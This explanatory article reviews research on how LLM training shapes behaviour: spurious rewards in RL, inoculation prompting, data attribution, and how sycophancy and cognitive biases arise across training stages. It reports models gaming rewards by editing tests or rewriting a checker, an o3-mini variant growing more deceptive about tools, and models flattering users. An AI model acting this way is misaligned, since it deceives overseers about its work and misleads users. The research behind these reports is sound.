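If reward works by amplifying what a model already does, even a bad reward might improve a model with the right habits. Shao, Li and colleagues tested this in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model from Alibaba specialized for math. They trained it under different reward rules with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares each response with others to the same prompt. The table shows each rule's gain over the starting score of 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

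| What earned the reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| The model's most common answer, on problems where it was wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Some of these rewards carry more information than they seem to, though the effect of the coin-toss reward is harder to explain. A wrong answer may come from mostly correct reasoning, and the model must state an answer clearly to earn the reward. The training that rewarded wrong answers also used a different selection of problems.

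The same rewards improved other models far less. OLMo2-7B gained substantially only from correct rewards, and Llama models often stayed the same or got worse. Shao and colleagues traced part of the difference to a tendency to write Python code while solving a problem, even though the model couldn't run the code. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code in 65% of its answers, and 60.9% of those answers were correct, compared with 28.0% of the others. After training with random rewards, as many as 95.6% of its answers contained code.

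Shao and colleagues then changed the habit directly. Making Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin each answer with a sentence about using Python raised its score by 15.0 points without any training. The same sentence lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 21.6 points. OLMo2-7B-SFT wrote code in 98% of its answers but did better without it. Rewarding wrong answers made this model worse, but when they gave that reward only to answers without code, its score rose by 5.5 points. A reward can therefore raise or lower a model's score depending on what the model was doing before.

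### Did the random rewards really help?

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu later compared the starting scores in seven papers, including this one, with official or standardized results. They found that most of the papers had reported starting scores that were too low, which made the gains look larger. A model can also score badly because it writes its answer in the wrong format, so some of the gain may come from learning the format.

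In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu, Zhang and colleagues suspected that the test problems were in Qwen's pretraining data. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. The model completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and correctly answered 53.6% of the unfinished problems. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer set of problems, Qwen's completion rate fell to zero. When Wu and colleagues trained the model on freshly generated arithmetic, only correct rewards produced steady gains, and random rewards made training unstable. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise suggests that spurious rewards make the model switch from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

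Researchers also dispute how random rewards can push a model in any direction. GRPO compares each reward with the group's average, so the effects of random rewards should cancel out over time. Shao and colleagues pointed to *clipping*, a rule that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token at 50% can rise to 60%, while a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. They thought this favored behaviors the model already had, and when they turned clipping off, the reliable improvement disappeared.

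Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, got the opposite result. Their runs often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. Clipping affected no more than 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that its effect was at least 17 times smaller than that of the ordinary update. The score of a version of Llama trained on a stronger model's reasoning also rose, from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps, before the run without clipping broke down.

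Chen and colleagues argue that stronger models benefit from random rewards because the rewards do less damage to them. If $n$ of $G$ responses are correct, they calculate the expected damage as $n(G-n)/G$. With 16 responses, that is 4 if half are correct and 1.75 if 14 are. But it is also 1.75 if only 2 are correct, so low damage doesn't require a strong model. The "damage" also equals the signal that correct rewards would have given, so random rewards leave an average signal of zero. The formula therefore measures how much signal is lost but doesn't explain where an improvement comes from.

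The best evidence that the starting model matters is an experiment in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026). It trained two checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, one from the end of pretraining and one after 5 billion tokens of midtraining, on identical saved responses with identical random rewards. When trained on responses written by the earlier checkpoint, the earlier checkpoint gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. When trained on responses written by the later checkpoint, they gained 2.9 and 13.7. Since the responses and rewards were the same, the difference must come from the models. Leaked answers are unlikely to explain the gains because the test used synthetic arithmetic problems.

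Mao and colleagues also trained checkpoints on new responses generated by the checkpoints themselves. Very early in pretraining, after 34 billion tokens, neither correct nor random rewards raised the score by more than about half a point. At the end of pretraining, correct rewards added 79.5 points to a starting score of 2.5%, while random rewards added 4.3. After the first 5 billion tokens of midtraining, random rewards added 26.8 points on average, though four of the eight runs produced most of that gain. At some later checkpoints, random rewards lowered scores, in the worst case by an average of 11.8 points.

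Performance still improved when random tokens replaced each question, as long as the prompt kept the instruction to solve a math problem. One checkpoint rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% with the instruction but never got above 23% without it. Random rewards can therefore bring out a skill that the prompt suggests, but whether they do on a given run depends partly on chance.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026) considers the cause of these gains unsettled, because the studies used different prompts, clipping rules and models. The task also matters, since *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that spurious rewards helped Llama on only two of the kinds of logic puzzle it tested. But the 79.5-point gain is a good reason not to conclude that rewards only bring out abilities the model already has, because at that checkpoint a correct reward added about 75 points more than an incorrect one.

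### The same reward with a different prompt

A model can also earn a reward by cheating (*reward hacking*), for example by editing a test so that it always passes. This too depends on the starting model. According to *Checking the Checkers*, Llama-3.1-8B resisted reward hacking even after researchers primed it to cheat, while Qwen models of similar size did not.

A model that learns to cheat may also start to misbehave in other ways, but this can be hard to detect. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examined a version of o3-mini that had learned to cheat on coding tests during reinforcement learning. The model showed 0% misalignment on the main test, but its rate of deception about tools rose during training, while a comparison model's fell.

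One countermeasure, *inoculation prompting*, keeps the reward unchanged but asks for the unwanted behavior in the training prompt, then removes the request after training. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on math problems with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model learned both habits. When every training example included an instruction to speak Spanish, the model answered in English once the instruction was removed, though still often in capitals.

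The same method worked on emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues told the model during training that it was a malicious assistant. It still learned to write insecure code but became much less misaligned on other subjects. They suggest that the instruction makes the bad examples less surprising, so training changes the model's general behavior less. A similar prompt that didn't mention the bad behavior didn't help, which supports this explanation. Later work cited in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) attributes part of the benefit to having any fixed prompt during training.

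Those experiments used supervised fine-tuning. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tried the method in reinforcement learning, on arithmetic puzzles where the model could rewrite the program that checked its solution. During training, the prompt described this loophole, and two Qwen models used it nearly 100% of the time. When the researchers removed the description, the cheating almost disappeared. The models had apparently learned to cheat only when told about the loophole.

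GRPO may also help explain this. If the prompt makes every response in a group cheat successfully, they all earn the same reward and the update is zero. The model then has fewer chances to learn cheating as a general habit. With an ordinary prompt, one cheating response among fifteen honest failures would push the model strongly toward cheating.

Anthropic has used the method on its own models. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* reports that MacDiarmid and colleagues applied it to reward hacking in production reinforcement learning in 2025 and, citing Anthropic's risk reports, that the company trained Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview with it. The paper also cites a 2026 finding that the method protects only partially in reinforcement learning. Measuring that protection takes many runs because results vary with the random seed. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026),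 models that differed only in their seed started misbehaving several hundred steps apart, and some never did, with or without the inoculating prompt.

### When the model writes its own training data

In supervised training, a developer could measure how much one example contributed to a model's final behavior by training again without it and leaving the rest of the data unchanged. In reinforcement learning, removing an early response also changes the data that come after it.

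*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) separates two questions this raises. *Replay* removes the example's effect but keeps all the later responses unchanged. *Intervention* removes its effect and lets the changed model write new responses. The two can give opposite answers, as in this invented example.

An early response makes a model clumsier, which lowers its score on a final test by 2 points. It also raises, from 20% to 60%, the chance that the model will try a better method on the next problem. If the model tries that method, training reinforces it and the final score is 50. Otherwise the score is 40. Both scores are before the 2-point loss.

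| | Model tries the better method | Model does not | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the early response | 48 (60% chance) | 38 (40% chance) | 44 |
| Without it | 50 (20% chance) | 40 (80% chance) | 42 |

Removing the early response always improves the score by 2 points under replay, whichever method the model tried, but lowers the expected score by 2 points under intervention. A developer who relied on replay would therefore remove a useful example.

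Rege proves that such reversals can happen even in a learning problem with two choices and two rounds. Knowing the replay result for every possible continuation isn't enough to rule them out, because those results don't show how removing the example changes the probability of each continuation.

The problem is easier in two situations. The first is when the learner affects future data only through its own choices and the rule for updating it is known. Researchers can then reweight past runs by how much more or less likely the changed learner would have been to make the same choices. Reinforcement learning on a fixed list of math problems comes close to meeting these conditions. But the method needs data covering whatever the changed model might do, and a developer usually has only one run. The second situation is when learning steps are small, which makes replay more accurate. In Rege's two-choice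 problem, the gap between replay and intervention shrinks with the square of the learning rate, so halving the rate cuts the gap to roughly a quarter.

Reinforcement learning does update language models in tiny steps, but it takes many of them, and Rege's proof doesn't establish how small the gap would be over a full training run. Replay is still useful for other questions, such as how two models learn from the same data, which Mao and colleagues compared by keeping the responses fixed. Their comparison couldn't show what either model would have become if it had kept writing its own responses.

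## Which stage of training does a trait come from?

Knowing which stage of training produced a trait helps a developer remove it. To identify the stage, researchers measure the trait at every checkpoint a developer has released, from the base model to the finished assistant. They also exchange stages between models, for example by fine-tuning one base model on the data made for another, to see which stage the trait depends on.

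Measuring a trait at the checkpoint after each stage shows how much that stage added to the ones before it. Suppose a base model flatters users in 20% of its replies, and the rate rises to 60% after SFT and 62% after preference training. Preference training added 2 points, but it might have added 40 if the developer had skipped SFT, since both stages could teach the same habit. Each new stage also changes the text, the learning rate and often the objective at the same time, so the rise during SFT doesn't prove that the SFT data caused it.

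Training every base model on every fine-tuning dataset can separate the effects of pretraining from those of fine-tuning. But it explains only the differences between models, not a habit they all share.

### Thirty-two biases in two pretrained models

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, used a design they call *cross-tuning* to trace the source of cognitive biases, the systematic errors of judgment that psychologists have documented in people. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets: Tulu-2, which consists of conversations, and Flan, which collects over 1,000 language tasks. They used three seeds for each combination, which produced 12 models.

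They tested 32 biases by comparing pairs of prompts. To test anchoring, for example, one prompt asks a manager what share of equipment to set aside for a project. The other asks the same question, but only after asking whether the manager intends to set aside more than 74%. The score ranges from −1 to 1, and is positive if the model gives higher answers to the second prompt and negative if it gives lower ones.

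Each model then has a list of 32 scores, and the distance between two lists measures how different the models' biases are. To find out whether the models group better by pretrained model or by instruction data, the researchers used the *silhouette score*. For one model it is

$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

where $a$ is its average distance from the other models in its own group and $b$ is its average distance from the models in the other group. A score near 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and a score near 0 means that the groups hardly differ. The last column repeats the calculation with a separate score for each of 6,000 scenarios.

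| How the models are grouped | Silhouette, 32 biases | Distance within groups | Distance between groups | Silhouette, 6,000 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 | 0.006 |
| By instruction data | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 | 0.034 |
| By pretrained model | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 | 0.066 |
| By a clustering algorithm | 0.104 | 1.203 | 1.334 | 0.052 |

Grouping by pretrained model was best or tied for best on both silhouette scores, even compared with an algorithm that could choose any grouping. Itzhak and colleagues concluded that pretraining is the main source of the biases.

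Pretraining clearly ranks above instruction data, but both differences are small. Models with different pretraining were only 12% further apart than models with the same pretraining, and for instruction data the difference was 4%. Most of the distance between two models therefore comes from something else, and the random seed is an obvious candidate. Three OLMo models that differed only in their seed scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 on status-quo bias, the preference for leaving things as they are.

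Some biases followed the pretrained model much more closely. On one measure of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, all six fine-tuned OLMo models scored below zero and all six fine-tuned T5 models scored above it. Neither model had shown a significant bias on this measure before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning brought the bias out and the pretrained model determined its direction, so the bias came from an interaction between the two stages.

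In this experiment, "pretraining" includes differences in architecture, objective and model size as well as data. OLMo has a single stack of layers and was trained to predict the next token. T5 has one stack to process the input and another to generate the output, and it was trained to fill in missing stretches of text. The experiment therefore can't single out the data as the cause, since architecture or objective could explain the result equally well. Isolating the effect of the data would require pretraining the same network on two corpora, which Itzhak and colleagues considered too expensive.

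They did repeat the analysis on six models that other groups had made from Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, two pretrained models that are much more alike in architecture and objective. Grouping by pretrained model again gave a higher silhouette score than grouping by instruction data (0.096 against 0.014). But six models can be split into two equal groups in only ten ways, so even a perfect result would have about a one in ten chance of arising by luck.

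### Gemini with only pretraining and SFT

A developer can also stop training early and compare the result with the finished model. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), an informal research update, did this with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The team ran SFT on the pretrained-only version of each model, using Gemini's own data mixture, and compared the results with the production models, which had also been through later stages such as reinforcement learning.

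One set of tests posed dilemmas in which a model could make a misaligned choice, and recorded how often the model seemed to detect that it was being tested. Others measured refusals of harmless requests and unsafe answers to harmful ones. In a test of reward hacking, the model had to make a program run faster, as measured by a timing script it could not edit. The team also ran both versions on 50,000 anonymized prompts from real users and had other models look for unwanted behavior in the replies, though it warned that many of the flagged cases were probably false alarms.

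The SFT-only models scored very close to the production models across these tests, which the team had not expected. The team concluded that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from pretraining and SFT combined, and that SFT is a good place to intervene. It cautioned against applying the finding to other model families and said it might not hold for future versions of Gemini.

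In the comments, one reader suggested that Google might be bad at reinforcement learning for safety, in which case the result would show only that Google's later stages did little. The reader also thought that the dilemma tests might miss the properties that reinforcement learning affects. Another asked how the effect divides between pretraining and SFT, which can't be determined without testing a pretrained-only model. Others asked whether "SFT" covered all later training with a cross-entropy loss, and whether the data and settings were exactly those of the production models.

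The first objection is serious because the experiment measures what Google's later stages added to Google's SFT. The result is useful to Google, but a laboratory with stronger reinforcement learning could get a different answer. Even at Google, the finding hasn't led to an easy fix. The team's follow-up, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, reports that removing the SFT examples with unwanted properties often works poorly.

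### How preference training could increase sycophancy

Sycophancy is the tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. Researchers have traced its origin in more detail than that of any other trait, and they have disagreed about the answer. They usually suspect preference training, because people may prefer answers that agree with them.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this would happen. They start from the ideal result of RLHF, in which training multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Suppose a user states a false belief and the model agrees with probability $p$ before training. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the responses that agree and $m_0$ its average over those that correct the user. The probability of agreeing then changes by

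$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1-m_0)}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}$$

Agreement increases exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. If the model is already almost certain to correct the user, $p(1-p)$ is close to zero, so a modest bias in the reward has little effect.

Because these are averages of exponentials, a few very high rewards can outweigh many low ones. Suppose every correction earns a reward of 1, while 5% of agreeing responses earn 5 and the rest earn 0. Agreeing earns only 0.25 on average. Training lowers a 50% rate of agreement to about 48% if the penalty for change is strong ($\beta=10$), but raises it to 75% if the penalty is weak ($\beta=1$).

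The bias in the reward has to come from the people who compare responses. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may choose a response because it is supportive, or because they share the user's misconception. If shared misconceptions matter, sycophancy should be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses.

To find out how common biased rewards are, the team added false suggestions from the user to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The team then had a model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. With more responses to choose from, the selected responses became more sycophantic on the prompts where agreeing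 scored higher and less sycophantic on the others.

This supports the mechanism, but it also means the reward was higher for truthful answers on most prompts. Under the theory, whether preference training makes a model more sycophantic overall depends on the reward, the prompts and how the model behaved beforehand.

### Three pipelines and three tests

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, checked the usual explanation against the released checkpoints of SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B, using three tests. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question when the user argues against it. The Perez test measures how often a model sides with a political, philosophical or technical opinion the user has expressed, so 50% is neutral. ELEPHANT measures how often a model giving personal advice validates the user's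 feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic responses at each stage.

| Test | Model | Base | SFT | Preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
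| Perez | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Perez | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In every row, the SFT model's score is at least 92% of the preference-trained model's. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Yang and colleagues concluded that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy.

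The 92% figure for Tülu 3 on the Perez test is a ratio of two scores that both include the base model's score, so it doesn't measure the share of the trait that one stage caused. The score rose by 19.9 points from the base model to the preference-trained model, with 12.7 points from SFT and 7.2 from preference training. Preference training therefore accounts for 36% of the rise.

OLMo 3's score on the Perez test rose by 11.7 points in the last stage, reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards (final column). That is a larger increase than either SFT or preference training produced on this test.

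Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They recorded a model's internal activations on answers that agreed with the user and answers that did not, and took the average difference as a "sycophancy direction". They then measured how far each training example moved the activations in that direction. SFT and preference examples scored about the same on average for two of the three models. But the models trained on 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples as preference examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets for each model were all SFT datasets.

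This evidence is weaker than the checkpoint scores. The top datasets contained many words such as "pleased" and "glad", so the direction may partly measure a cheerful tone. Counting examples also understates the effect of preference training, where the model learns from the difference between a chosen and a rejected response. In all three families, the chosen responses scored higher on the sycophancy direction than the rejected ones.

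### Who wrote the preference pairs?

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect of preference training in the same OLMo 3 pipeline, in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that all their models could answer correctly, then had the user object in one of 11 ways, such as "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong! Try again." The SFT model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time and the DPO model 32%. The SFT score on this test is therefore 38% of the preference-trained score, compared with the 92% reported above.

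Both studies measured how often a model abandons a correct answer, but they applied different pressure. Yang and colleagues used rebuttals written by GPT-5.5, which escalated from a simple objection to one with made-to-order justifications and citations. The SFT model already gave in to these rebuttals 60.5% of the time. Blank and colleagues mostly used short objections with no argument, which a model can learn to give in to later in training.

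In half of OLMo 3's preference pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen response and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected one. Qwen3-32B was 22.5 times as sycophantic as Qwen3-0.6B. When Blank and colleagues trained on these pairs alone, sycophancy rose to 35%. When they swapped the labels, so that the small model's responses counted as chosen, sycophancy fell to 0.6%.

They then trained 15 students with different pairs of teachers. The logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variance in the students' rates. The responses themselves looked harmless. Only 11 examples in the dataset had a user correcting a fact, and a judge model found agreement with the user's stance in 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones. Removing the 60,000 most suspicious examples did not reduce the sycophancy.

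The size of the increase also depended on the objective. SFT on the chosen responses alone produced less than half of DPO's increase, while six other methods that contrast good and bad responses matched or exceeded DPO. Under the same objective, the effect varied with the teacher.

This helps explain why preference training doesn't always increase sycophancy. Tülu 3's official preference training slightly reduced it on both this test and SycEval. The responses in its preference data came from a varied pool of models, and GPT judged them. When Blank and colleagues rewrote the pairs with the two Qwen models, Tülu 3's sycophancy more than doubled during DPO.

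*Value Drifts* (2025) similarly found that SFT largely set the positions models take on questions of value. Training on common preference datasets hardly changed those positions, because the chosen and rejected responses expressed similar values. Preference training did change them when the researchers widened the difference in values between the chosen and rejected responses.

### Gap and push

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) argued that earlier studies disagreed partly because they counted changed answers. Whether a model changes its answer depends on both how strongly the user influences it and how confident it was initially.

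They separated the two on multiple-choice questions. Let $a$ be the model's own answer and $x$ another option, which the user suggests. The *gap* is the model's lead for its own answer,

$$\text{gap}=\log p(a)-\log p(x)$$

and the *push* is the amount by which the suggestion reduces the gap. The model can switch to $x$ only if the push is at least as large as the original gap.

Suppose a base model gives its own answer a probability of 80% and option C 10%, a gap of 2.1 in log-odds. The user writes "I think the answer is C", which shifts the log-odds by 2.5 toward C, so the model switches to C. After further training, the model gives its own answer 98% and option C 1%, a gap of 4.6, and the same shift of 2.5 no longer changes its answer. Someone who counted changed answers would conclude that training had made the model less sycophantic, although the user influences it as much as before.

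Yao and colleagues applied this to 13 checkpoints from five lineages, including OLMo 2, Tülu 3 and several other models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Post-training multiplied the gap by about 2 to 20, depending on the lineage and dataset. Accuracy did not improve to a similar degree.

Every base model deferred to claims in the prompt. A suggestion from a professor shifted their answers more than one from a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". Across ten such comparisons on four datasets, the difference had the same direction in the base model and the finished model trained from it in 196 of 200 cases. Later training made the differences larger in OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. Much of the shift had little to do with deference, since the sentence "One of the listed options is B" had at least half the effect of a professor's endorsement of B.

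The result was different in conversations where the user responded to a correct answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The base models mostly kept their answers, but every later checkpoint changed more correct answers than its base model did at the same level of certainty. Even on the fifth of questions where they were most certain, the finished models changed between 6% and 52% of their correct answers. Tülu 3 was most likely to change its answer after SFT, and DPO reduced this tendency. OLMo 2 became more likely to do so at every stage.

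The two results reconcile several earlier findings. Studies that put the user's opinion in the prompt found sycophancy in base models, while studies that had the user object to the model's answer found that later training added it. Both sets of studies could be right about the behavior they measured.

Yang and colleagues' users named other answers and argued for them, which may explain why their base models gave up 59% to 78% of their correct answers in conversation. Yao and colleagues found that Llama-3.1's base model, which Tülu 3 starts from, kept most of its answers after a bare objection but gave up about half when the user named an alternative. Yang and colleagues' figure for the same model was 59%. The evidence on bare objections is also thin, since it comes from only three base models. The team left out OLMo 2's base model because it stopped answering with a letter in the second turn.

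Studies of models' internal activations disagree in a similar way. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, found a direction for sycophancy within the first 0.22% of OLMo 3's pretraining, and adding it to the finished model's activations still changed that model's behavior. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) concluded that later training largely shapes such directions. An early direction shows that the model can represent sycophancy, which is closer to a capability than to a disposition to flatter.

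### The same amount on different questions

The largest study of the question covers 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, gave models short moral dilemmas, supplied the model's first verdict themselves, and then had the user disagree. In most lineages, models already tended to give in before SFT. From base model to final model, this tendency typically changed by about 11 percentage points, rising in some lineages and falling in others.

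In OLMo 3 7B, the effect of an opposing opinion rose from 24 to 59 points within 2,000 steps during midtraining, when data containing instructions was added. But in Apertus 8B, another open model, the effect stayed low until SFT. So a trait can be present in a base model and still come from instruction data. A study that starts from OLMo 3's released base model would attribute the rise to pretraining.

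Huang and Cai also recorded the questions on which each model changed its answer under pressure. In one dilemma, a narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. The chance that Hermes-3 would abandon its verdict rose from 12% to 94% when the user disagreed. For Meta's own assistant, it rose only from 49% to 60%, although both models come from the same Llama-3.1 8B base.

Huang and Cai predicted which questions would sway Tülu 3 8B under pressure, starting from how checkpoints answered without pressure. Adding the effect of pressure on Tülu 3's own DPO checkpoint removed 85% of the remaining error, while the same information about another model trained from the same base removed only 19%. This pattern was typical, except in OLMo 3 models that went straight from the base to reinforcement learning without SFT. For those, adding the effect of pressure on the base model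 removed between 33% and 94% of the error.

How much a model gives in and on which prompts can therefore come from different stages of training. Comparing averages, as in the comparison of SFT-only and production Gemini, would not show this, because two models with the same rate of misbehavior may misbehave on different prompts.

### Can preferences enter through SFT?

Yang and colleagues infer that developers' choices of data may contribute more to sycophancy than human preferences do. But they acknowledge that frontier models wrote much of the SFT data, and that those models had already been through preference training. If people's preference for agreement made those models more sycophantic, the models trained on their outputs could have learned sycophancy during SFT. A checkpoint study would then attribute the effect to SFT, even though it began in the preference training of the earlier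 models.

The results so far are compatible with this. SFT on the chosen responses from OLMo 3's preference data, about half of which came from the sycophantic Qwen3-32B, raised the model's sycophancy, though much less than DPO did. That experiment had no comparison with SFT on responses from less sycophantic teachers, so something else about the extra training could explain the rise. Yang and colleagues also found that a dataset of human preferences scored lower on their sycophancy direction than the SFT data did, but this doesn't show how preference training changes what a teacher writes, which is the question here.

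A direct test would use two teachers that differ only in preference training. A researcher could take one SFT checkpoint, train a copy of it on human preferences, and have both models answer the same prompts. The researcher would then run SFT on students with the same base model, using one teacher's responses for each student, and repeat this with several seeds. If the students of the preference-trained teacher were more sycophantic, the effect of human preferences would have reached them through SFT.

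Preference training also changes other things about a teacher, such as the length and quality of its answers, so a third teacher would help. Shapira and colleagues describe a correction that subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief. A teacher trained with that penalty would otherwise learn from mostly the same preferences. If its student were less sycophantic than the ordinary preference-trained teacher's student, the difference would point to the teachers' sycophancy as the cause rather than their general style. The researcher should also repeat the test with students from a different model family, to make subliminal learning a less likely explanation.

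## How do influence functions trace behavior to training examples?

Comparing checkpoints can show that a behavior increased during SFT, but not which SFT examples caused it. *Training data attribution* estimates how much each example contributed to a given behavior. The direct approach is *counterfactual retraining*, which means leaving an example out, training again and comparing the two models. Testing every SFT example for OLMo 2 1B this way would take 861,812 runs, even with one seed each. Influence functions avoid retraining by using calculus to estimate these results from an existing model.

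### What the score is supposed to predict

An attribution method needs a number $f(\theta)$ that measures the behavior of a model with weights $\theta$. For a single output, $f$ could be the log-probability of the reply "Yes, you can see the Great Wall from the Moon". For a disposition such as sycophancy, it could be the log-probability of agreeing with the user minus that of correcting them, averaged over several hundred prompts. The output or behavior to explain is called the *query*.

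The method also needs a definite change to the data. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues separate three such changes in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026):

| Change to the data | Quantity | A developer's question |
|---|---|---|
| Remove example $z$ | $f(\theta_{-z})-f(\theta)$, over the randomness of training | What if the data had never included this document? |
| Change the weight of $z$ slightly | $\partial f(\theta_\varepsilon)/\partial\varepsilon$ at $\varepsilon=0$, where $z$ has weight $1+\varepsilon$ | What if this document counted for 1% more? |
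| Replace mixture $w$ with mixture $w'$ | $f(\theta_{w'})-f(\theta_w)$ | What if textbooks replaced half of the forum posts? |

An influence function calculates how a model's behavior would change if a training example were given slightly more or less weight. Researchers mostly use it to predict the effect of removing the example, and sometimes of replacing it, but Matlin and colleagues warn that an estimate for one kind of change doesn't justify conclusions about another.

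### Deriving the formula

Influence functions come from robust statistics. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted them to modern machine learning. The derivation starts from the average loss over $N$ training examples:

$$J(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}L(z_i,\theta)$$

Here $L(z_i,\theta)$ is the loss on example $z_i$, and $\hat\theta$ is the weights that minimize $J$. If one example $z$ gets extra weight $\varepsilon$, training minimizes $J(\theta)+\varepsilon L(z,\theta)$ instead, and the best weights become a function of $\varepsilon$. Setting $\varepsilon=-1/N$ cancels the example's term in $J$, which amounts to removing the example.

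At a minimum the gradient is zero, so

$$\nabla J(\theta(\varepsilon))+\varepsilon\,\nabla L(z,\theta(\varepsilon))=0$$

This holds for every small $\varepsilon$, so the derivative of the left side with respect to $\varepsilon$ must also be zero. Taking that derivative is called implicit differentiation. At $\varepsilon=0$ it gives

$$H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon}+\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon}=-H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

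The *Hessian* $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $J$, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by $-1/N$ gives the estimated effect of removal on the weights, and the chain rule turns it into an effect on the query:

$$f(\theta_{-z})-f(\hat\theta)\;\approx\;\frac{1}{N}\,\nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. $\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$ is the direction in which the loss on $z$ rises fastest. Training on $z$ pushes the weights the opposite way, so removing $z$ lets them move in this direction. $H^{-1}$ adjusts for the rest of the data, allowing a large movement in directions where the loss is nearly flat and a small one where it curves sharply. $\nabla f(\hat\theta)$ measures how much this movement changes the query.

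Koh and Liang showed why the inverse Hessian matters with a simple classifier that told handwritten 1s from 7s. Many training images of a 7 made the classifier less likely to recognize the test image as a 7. But when the inverse Hessian was left out of the calculation, every training image with the same label as the test image seemed to help, and every image with the other label seemed to hurt.

### A model with one weight

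Fitting $y=\theta x$ by least squares to the points (1, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 6) gives

$$\theta=\frac{\sum xy}{\sum x^2}=\frac{15}{6}=2.5$$

With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient for each point is $x(\theta x-y)$, which comes to 1.5, 0.5 and −2. Each point adds $x^2$ to the curvature, for a total of 6. The influence function therefore estimates how much removing a point changes $\theta$ by dividing that point's gradient by 6.

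| Removed point | New $\theta$ | Actual change | Estimated change | Share of the curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2.8 | +0.30 | +0.25 | 1/6 |
| (1, 2) | 2.6 | +0.10 | +0.08 | 1/6 |
| (2, 6) | 1.5 | −1.00 | −0.33 | 4/6 |

The estimate is least accurate for (2, 6), the point with the most influence on $\theta$. Removing it leaves only 2 of the 6 units of curvature, so $\theta$ actually changes by −2/2. The estimate is −2/6 because it still uses the original curvature.

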